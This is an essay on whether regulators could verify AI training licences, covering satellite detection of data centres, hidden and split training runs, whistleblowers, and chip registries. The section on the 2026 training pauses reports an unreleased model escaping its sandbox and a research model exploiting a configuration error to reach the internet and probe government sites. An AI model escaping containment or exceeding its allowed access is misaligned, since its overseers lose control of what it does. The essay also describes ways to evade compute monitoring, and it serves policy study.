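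Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a map of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By November 2026, the map covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that these sites have 45% of world capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%.

That share is an unreliable guide to the chance that outsiders would find a secret site. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centers and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the share is too low to the extent that outsiders could find some of the missing capacity if they looked. But it is also inflated because few of the owners were hiding their sites. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then uses satellite images to determine their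 exact locations. The Federation of American Scientists considers such images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

### Chips and megawatts for a given run

The earlier figure of about 29,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP assumes that each chip, in 100 days at 40% of its full speed, delivers

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the number of chips it needs. Multiplying the number of chips by 1 kW, which is roughly right for an H100, gives the power it needs.

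Newer chips reduce both figures. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene can perform 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second on 824 MW of IT power. That speed is for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. They are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the 10¹⁵ figure. The last two columns of the table apply Abilene's figures to the same 100 days at 40% use.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Older chips | Power | B200s with 8-bit numbers | Power |
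|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 580 | 1.2 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 5,800 | 12 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 58,000 | 120 MW |

The number of chips falls by 80% and the power by about 60%. Most of the power saving comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which H100s also support, so a developer that already has H100s can get much of it without buying new chips.

Meanwhile, data centers have grown. In mid-2024 the leading ones each had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual threshold, would have used roughly 15% to 30% of one's capacity for 100 days. The same run would need 1.4% of Abilene's current capacity over the same period. If OpenAI could use the whole campus at the same 40% utilization, the run would take about 34 hours. Epoch AI's page on Abilene, updated on 1 November 2026, lists five high-resolution satellite images, the latest from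 27 July. Many such runs could be completed one after another between two of those images.

The arithmetic is more useful for ruling sites out. A data center with 3 MW of IT power and chips as efficient as Abilene's would need 400 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a licensing body could give it a low priority. (Sites too small to find from outside are a separate problem.) The arithmetic rules out very little at Abilene, which could deliver about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

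### What the building does not reveal

Suppose a licensing body has all of Epoch AI's information about Abilene and wants to know whether somebody there is training a model without a licence. The body knows where the campus is, roughly how many chips it holds and when each building opened.

The fans outside a data centre look the same whether the chips inside are training a model or serving users. During training, though, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls each time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected that cycle in simulated readings from a fast power meter at the site. A thermal camera in orbit is unlikely to detect it, because the cooling water and metal take far longer than a second to warm up or cool down.

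The licensing body also cannot see whose model is on the chips. At Abilene, the companies have disclosed that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The 900 MW site next door could easily be mistaken for an extension of the same campus, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to expand there and Microsoft took the site. AI companies often rent computing capacity under secret contracts, and several customers may share one building, so an outsider can identify a building's owner without knowing who is training in it.

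To estimate a training run's FLOP, an observer needs to know the type of chip, the share of chips in use, how efficiently they work and for how long. Power alone can mislead even about computing capacity. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than the one in Abilene (1,037 MW compared with 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents compared with 1,019,000). Average power consumption at the sites on Epoch AI's map is typically 60% to 80% of power capacity, but that doesn't show how much of the work is training.

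The licensing body can check its own files to see whether the run has a licence, but it has to know which run to look up. At Colossus, the permit covered turbines, so people could compare it with the turbines they saw. A training licence would cover a computation, and the images show nothing to compare it with.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026, which gives a rough test of what outsiders can see. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it had paused frontier training work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only the latest models intended for release, and only their reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to the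 results. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday, 25 September. But OpenAI later said, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start around 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped one run on the 20th and others on the 25th, but no public measurement shows whether it did.

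The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed training was still suspended. Anthropic also announced a pause in some of its training at the end of August, and the public evidence for the pause is its own statement.

No one outside the companies appears to have confirmed any of these pauses, and the news reports rely on their statements. Epoch AI's timeline for Abilene records new buildings coming into service on 10 September and around 1 November, but no interruption in training. Its latest high-resolution image predates both of OpenAI's announcements.

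Transluce, an outside evaluator of AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. The agents left traces because they acted on other people's computers, which a training run does not have to do. Two other evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review but had not verified the company's fixes.

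A pause in training might not have changed much outside the building. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity for its new Astra model that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If OpenAI could move chips from training to serving users, those chips would have kept drawing power.

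Even if the chips went idle, the drop in power could be hard to notice. Suppose Abilene normally runs at 75% of capacity and the paused work accounts for a fifth of that load. If the chips doing that work drew no power, the load would fall to 60% of capacity, which is still within the usual range. Two more buildings had also come into service by 10 September, raising Abilene's IT power from 412 to 618 MW, and that increase could easily hide a fall of this size.

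The test has limits. The pauses were public and voluntary, so outsiders had little reason to spend money checking them. The utility's records might show a drop in consumption, and intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. But a licensing body that suspended a company's licence would need to know whether training had really stopped, and in these cases it would have had to rely on the company's own account.

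Outsiders can learn more if the company gives them access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, including METR and Transluce, who will get access to some models, source code and training data.

### The claim that compute is detectable

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for basing checks on computing power, or "compute". One is that compute is detectable. Large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, often in large data centers, which the brief argues makes compute easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

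Large data centers are easier to monitor than algorithms. An algorithm can fit on a memory stick, while a 100 MW data center needs rows of fans that a satellite can photograph. But algorithms are so hard to monitor that this comparison proves little. The evidence from Abilene and the other mapped sites supports the claim that outsiders can monitor the chips in large data centers, but not that they can tell what those chips compute. Step 3 of the argument against licensing, that frontier training reveals little, is therefore wrong about the data center but mostly right about the training run.

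The brief concedes that tamper-detecting power meters and similar devices could not verify the details of a computation, and that developers could avoid some checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The reporting system it describes relies on notification rather than on watching buildings. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out chips would check for that notification before granting access.

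This resembles the paired records for morphine, since two parties would have to report the same run. It could expose a customer who skips the notification, if the chip owner checks honestly. But xAI and Google own many of the chips they use, so there would be no second party to ask about runs on those chips.

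## Small and hidden training runs

Most of the data centers on Epoch AI's map belong to companies that were not trying to hide them. A developer without a licence would have a reason to hide its data center, and could start by building a smaller one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, ask how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer find it.

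They divide the enforcement of a compute threshold into three problems:

- Preventing escape: data centers that inspectors already monitor must not break the rules.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: newly made chips must go only to monitored data centers.
- Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

As a crude last resort against escape and uncontrolled acquisition, regulators can cut the power to a monitored building whose chips they cannot check, and governments can stop the handful of factories that make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first, because regulators cannot cut the power to a building they have not found. Detection would matter most when an agreement begins, because a hidden site could not grow if governments controlled every new chip after that.

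### From cooling towers to a shipping container

A data center differs from other buildings in a satellite image mainly in its cooling equipment, which varies with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other US buildings that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
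| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, roughly the area of a supermarket. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of big towers beside a supermarket-sized building would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need towers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside.

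The difference between 10 MW and 1 MW sites is less clear than these figures suggest. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, so they are about as rare as cooling towers on the smaller buildings. The 10 MW site stands out mainly because it has tall cooling towers on the ground, while an ordinary building of that size would have a small one on the roof.

Some licensing proposals apply to sites well below 10 MW. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters capable of at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s. A licensing body could not enforce either rule with satellites alone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals including these two, Aguirre's contains no method of finding hidden capacity.

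### The test behind the 10 MW limit

The 10 MW limit rests largely on one small test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to detect data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be lower. A perfect score on a small sample also leaves room for error. For example, a classifier that recognized 20 out of 20 large sites could have a true success rate as low as 86%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

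Finding a data center is also harder than recognizing one, because somebody has to choose which image to look at. A site can go unnoticed even if its owner isn't hiding it. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers below 100 MW, ten times the classifier's limit, are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It warned that together they could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

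### A hundred false alarms for each real site

Searching many buildings for a single hidden site produces mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate buildings, one of them hides a data center, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag about 100 innocent buildings. If it also has a 90% chance of flagging the real site, the probability that any particular flagged building is the right one is

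0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Inspectors who are allowed in could visit 100 buildings, but smaller sites have more candidate buildings. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings, and roughly 180,000 of them (3%) have central chillers. At the same error rate, a search for one 1 MW site among those 180,000 would wrongly flag 1,800 buildings in that country alone.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Electricity records could provide one where the utility cooperates, because a data center draws a steady load day and night. If this check also wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings, only one of the 100 false alarms will remain. But requiring both checks to flag a site raises the chance of missing the real one. If each check catches it 90% of the time, both catch it 81% of the time.

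In practice, the mistakes from the two checks would overlap. A large hospital could fail both because it has chillers and a steady load. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 of these mines. A 100-chip site draws 100 kW, and the United States has millions of electricity customers with similar loads.

Other sensors are better at confirming a suspicion than at searching. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even from an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run normally stays inside the building.

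### Sites that someone is hiding

All these estimates apply to owners who don't try to hide. Concealment generally means removing the feature that a sensor detects, or putting it where it seems normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The number of chips with no known owner, perhaps a million, sets only a loose upper limit.

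Sites of this size matter for a training licence because they can exceed the usual threshold. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the threshold, and 10,000 H100s would cross it in about 290 days.

The range is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the paper says concealment needs more research. It covers only specialized AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers. It leaves out legal and political obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation. The paper therefore helps estimate the deterrence condition's p, the chance of getting caught, but not its L, the penalty.

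### When the same model needs less computation

The 10 MW limit matters more because dangerous models may not always need far more power than that. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on older chips draws about 290 MW. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, reaching the same capability takes 97 MW after one year, 32 MW after two and 11 MW after three. If the computation falls by a factor of six each year, it takes about 8 MW after two years.

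In general, a capability that needs P megawatts today reaches the limit after

t = ln(P / 10) / ln(r)

years, where r is the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That puts r at about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Starting from 290 MW, the capability would reach the limit in a little over three years, or anywhere between two and six.

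This calculation assumes that the run takes equally long and uses the same chips. A developer could train for twice as long on half the power, and newer chips do more work per watt. With Abilene's chips, a 10 MW data center could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 120 days using 8-bit numbers, or about 230 days using 16-bit numbers. A run at the usual licensing threshold is therefore already close to the limit of what outsiders can recognize in satellite images, even without further gains in efficiency.

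Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. More small sites would then need a licence, but they would be no easier to detect.

How much a small hidden site matters also depends on the licence's purpose. If the licence is meant to control the most capable models in the world, the site may stay too far behind to matter, because large companies benefit from efficiency gains too. But if some fixed level of capability is dangerous, those gains will eventually let a small site reach it.

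### Runs spread over several sites

A developer could also divide the same total computation among several buildings. Companies already do this openly. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model, announced in 2023, across several of its own data centers linked by fast private connections.

Training over the ordinary internet is harder. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens using computers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, or roughly 1/1,700 of the usual threshold.

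The main difficulty in spreading a training run across several sites is communication. Chips in a single data center exchange results about once a second. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, which take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can compress the data and exchange it less often, but the copies of the model at different sites then diverge, and training may need more computation to reach the same quality. Each site also needs enough chips to hold and train a copy of the model, unless the developer splits the model between sites, which requires even more communication.

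*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. At 1 kW per chip, each site would draw 5 MW, which is below the limit of Clymer's test. According to the report, large runs will probably stay in a few big data centers as long as they are legal, but a developer breaking an international ban might spread the work out. The visibility of today's runs is therefore weak evidence that illegal ones would be visible.

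Splitting a run has a cost for the cheat, because outsiders have more places to find. The earlier example of 29,000 H100s would need six sites of about 5,000. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

Finding one site could lead investigators to the others, since they share staff, suppliers and data connections. But a single 29 MW site might have had a much higher chance of discovery than 47%, so splitting could still reduce the risk of detection.

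The same report recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers, partly because many small sites can act as one.

### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

The danger of small hidden projects depends on how fast they can progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, comes with an analysis of this question. The non-profit wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It recommends Plan A, an agreement in which the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centers that both can inspect.

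According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The analysis assumes that China tries to cheat and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The discussion also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. The scenario follows a smaller hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

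Hidden stocks of this size are plausible, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. But they are far larger than the sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to find. With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 400 MW, so the project would need either one very conspicuous data center or dozens of small ones. The AI Futures team thinks outsiders would very likely detect a project that big, but its argument about speed doesn't rely on this.

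Plan A argues that progress in AI depends heavily on computing capacity, for experiments as well as for the final training run. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, so the hidden project has about 1/200 of the capacity that open projects use for this work. It can copy any algorithm they publish, but it still has far fewer chips. Plan A therefore lets the open projects advance mainly by adding chips, and tries to slow the search for better algorithms.

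Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the conclusion that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of the scenario's text. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarizes an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, says about 99% of relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare.

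The decade depends on slowing algorithmic progress. Suppose a training run takes the open projects 100 days with all their research capacity. With one 200th of that capacity, the hidden project would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, however, the hidden project could do the run in 100 days after waiting about five years. At a factor of six it would wait three years. For the wait to last ten years, the yearly factor would have to stay below about 1.7, which is slower than the whole range that Ho and colleagues estimated. (This is cruder than the team's own model, which covers more than a single run.)

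In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader of the scenario raised a related objection, arguing that researchers who can publish freely will probably discover a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden improvements that work with far less computation than the leading projects use have been rare. That is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump, but gradual gains can also make modest hardware sufficient. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

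The team is also less certain than the figure of a decade may suggest. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about hidden projects, and that such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to speed up AI research.

Kokotajlo's team argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, because the open projects would stay ahead. If governments instead dismantled the chip industry and stopped open development, the same chips might support the most powerful AI project in the world. Hidden sites are therefore a smaller threat to a system that keeps granting licences than to a ban. One critic replied that a secret AI would have more to seize in a world full of chips and robots, so licensing would not remove the danger.

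### The people who know

Smaller sites leave weaker physical traces, but they still need staff. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, five include whistleblower protection and six include satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can be used to test many kinds of claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also recommends protections so that employees can credibly confirm what their employers say about AI development. Employees at a hidden site would have the harder task of revealing what their employer has not said.

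An insider can reveal what happens inside a building, which satellites cannot see. Foreign governments had known about Israel's Dimona nuclear site for more than 25 years when Mordechai Vanunu, a technician there, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it in 1986. His evidence showed what the site was making. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison, which helps explain why such sources are rare.

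The size of the staff makes a large difference. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance of speaking out in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 employees, the chance that at least one speaks is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 20 employees, the chance of a whistleblower is about 10%. The chance also depends on how long the project lasts, and even with 200 employees it is only 24% during a 100-day training run. Whistleblowers are therefore more of a threat to a hidden project that lasts for years than to one short run.

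Employees do not decide independently whether to reveal a secret training run. Soviet whaling crews, for example, kept their illegal catches secret for decades, partly because everyone faced the same punishment for revealing them. A licensing body could encourage people to speak by offering money, legal protection and somewhere safe to live. These offers would probably work better on a company's employees than on people in a secret military project, whose families the state can threaten.

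Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without waiting for people to volunteer information. A critic of Plan A guessed that espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a hidden project, though he gave no data. In the scenario described in *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, and inspectors can eventually use them to question people. No reliable lie detector is available for an agreement that starts sooner.

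Some people who never work at a hidden site could still expose it. Its operator has to buy thousands of chips, and the dealers who sell them, the brokers who arrange payment and the drivers who deliver them each know something about the purchase.

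## Tracking AI chips as traded goods

A developer that hides its building still needs AI chips, which it cannot make itself. A few companies make them, and most of the finished chips cross a border before anyone uses them. If a licensing body knew where every chip went, it could detect possible unlicensed training by looking for missing chips, which might be easier than examining thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

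### Where the supply chain is narrow

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, a disc 30 cm across. Factories print the finest circuits on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to avoid leaving the processor idle.

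| Stage | Companies | What they could count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Machines delivered to each factory | How many AI chips the factory makes with them |
| Processors | TSMC, for almost all | Wafers started, working processors | How many processors were really defective |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each buyer | Which chips the stacks end up in |
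| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished AI chips | Where the chips go next |

Counts from different suppliers can be checked against each other. Suppose packaging plants report finishing a million B200s, each with eight memory stacks, while the memory makers report delivering 8.4 million stacks for them. The extra 400,000 stacks would be enough for 50,000 more chips, so somebody would have to show that they were faulty or still in storage. As with the paired records for morphine, anyone cheating would need false figures from companies in at least two countries.

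Defective chips are a weak point in tracking. If a factory wrongly records 1% of a million good chips as scrap, 10,000 chips go untracked, enough for a hidden site that could cross the usual threshold. Inspectors would have to watch the factory destroy its rejects.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center is technically sufficient today. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. Even if smaller factories became useful later, they would be easier to find than the data centers they supplied. But nobody has yet run such a tracking system.

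### Chips smuggled to China

US export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls relied on paperwork and on sellers checking their customers, with no record of where each chip was, so they show what happens when chips are valuable and tracking is weak.

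Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, but roughly a third of China's. If gathered in one place, that many chips could carry out more than 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, each in 100 days.

The estimate, published on 29 April 2026, combines two methods. One starts from publicly alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduce this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increase it to account for unnoticed smuggling. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases reached China and outsiders had noticed 25% of the smuggling, the total would be 600,000. At 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000.

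Nobody has measured p, the chance that a chip smuggler gets caught. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% (a note to the same report puts the upper end at 60%). It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because counts of known cases or seizures do not show how many others went undetected. If 25% is about right, the deterrence condition requires a penalty more than three times the gain.

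The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost certain.

Most of the alleged total comes from two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. The prosecutors allege that this company could not have stored or used the servers it was buying and that most of them went on to China. They specify an amount only for April and May 2025, when they say servers worth $510 million reached China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had put a hold on shipments to the front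 company long before the allegations became public.

The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg's journalists compared records and found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, might be in storage or somewhere the count did not cover, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

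A chip registry would make checks like the Megaspeed comparison routine. That comparison worked because one company's inspection record could be compared with another source's import figures, and it needed no access to the place where the missing chips might be. But it came after the chips had gone, and it cannot show where they are.

Other evidence comes from dealers in China, who have little reason to hide because selling the restricted chips is legal there. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. If China joined an international licensing agreement, such sales would presumably become illegal, and fewer people would be willing to talk to journalists.

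In an October 2026 statement reported by Infobae, Nvidia called the chip diversion that officials and journalists had found insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has. By Epoch AI's figures, however, the alleged cases alone amount to a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

### Twenty million chips and their owners

A licensing body would also need to account for chips that companies bought before any agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world total at 20.2 million, based on Epoch AI's data. The paper calls these "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents, because 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of world capacity, which implies a total of about 22 million.

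Of the 20.2 million, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

An untraced chip isn't necessarily hidden. If a university buys 500 chips from a local dealer and announces the purchase on its website, Nvidia's accounts still show only a sale to a distributor. The university would presumably report its chips if a treaty required it. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for many of the untraced chips, which would leave about a million. They use that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

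The limit is approximate partly because traced chips can also be hidden. Epoch AI's account links chips to companies, not buildings, so a company that openly owns a million chips could put 50,000 of them in a site it doesn't disclose. Smuggled chips may also be listed under the wrong owner. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, which is close to the 1.12 million attributed to China. The smuggled chips are therefore probably listed elsewhere, perhaps under the companies that first bought them.

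The total is also uncertain. If it were 5% too low, another million chips would be unaccounted for, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole remainder. Subtracting one large estimate from another is therefore a poor way to find a small number of hidden chips.

### Registries and signal delay

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a record for each chip. The packaging plant would enter the chip's identity when it finished the chip, and each owner would report selling, moving or scrapping it. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such a registry.

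Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a data center declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 5% of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 60 chips from the register at random and asks to see them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If 1% of the chips are missing, an inspector needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector must also verify each chip's identity, because anyone can copy a serial number onto a label. This can be done with a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip returns an answer that only a device with that key could calculate.

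The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is without a visit. A trusted server sends the random number over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t, the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = ct / 2

where c is about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 km away. Several servers in different places narrow down the location further.

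Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore cannot get an answer from it in less than 17 milliseconds, and delaying the reply would only make the chip seem further away. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the secret key and put it in another device in Singapore, which is difficult if the chip is well designed.

Real networks add delays because cables take detours, light travels about a third slower in glass, and equipment along the way takes time to relay the message. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times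 the area of Singapore. At that accuracy, the method could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but not reliably from one in a data center across the strait in Malaysia.

That is good enough for many export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has gone to China. A training licence would require more, because a company could move chips from its declared data center to a warehouse 10 km away, and the signal delay might not show the move.

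A chip can also stop responding. It may have broken down, or its owner may have unplugged it, put it on an isolated network or sold it to a smuggler. The method therefore needs a rule that owners must explain why a chip is unresponsive, and it needs inspectors to check the explanations. If 1% of 20 million chips were unresponsive at any time, owners would have 200,000 to explain.

### The rules of late 2026

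The United States is moving towards tracking the chips it exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require exporters to use a security mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An attestation is only a signed statement, so the strength of the law would depend on which mechanisms BIS chose. The budget office expects the work to take ten extra employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

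A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

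The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It describes the audits as "periodic". Rehman (2026) criticizes this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because operators who can predict a visit can move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. Operators could also bring missing chips back for the day, which would invalidate the sampling calculation above.

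The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would help officials locate diverted chips, but would not let them switch the chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

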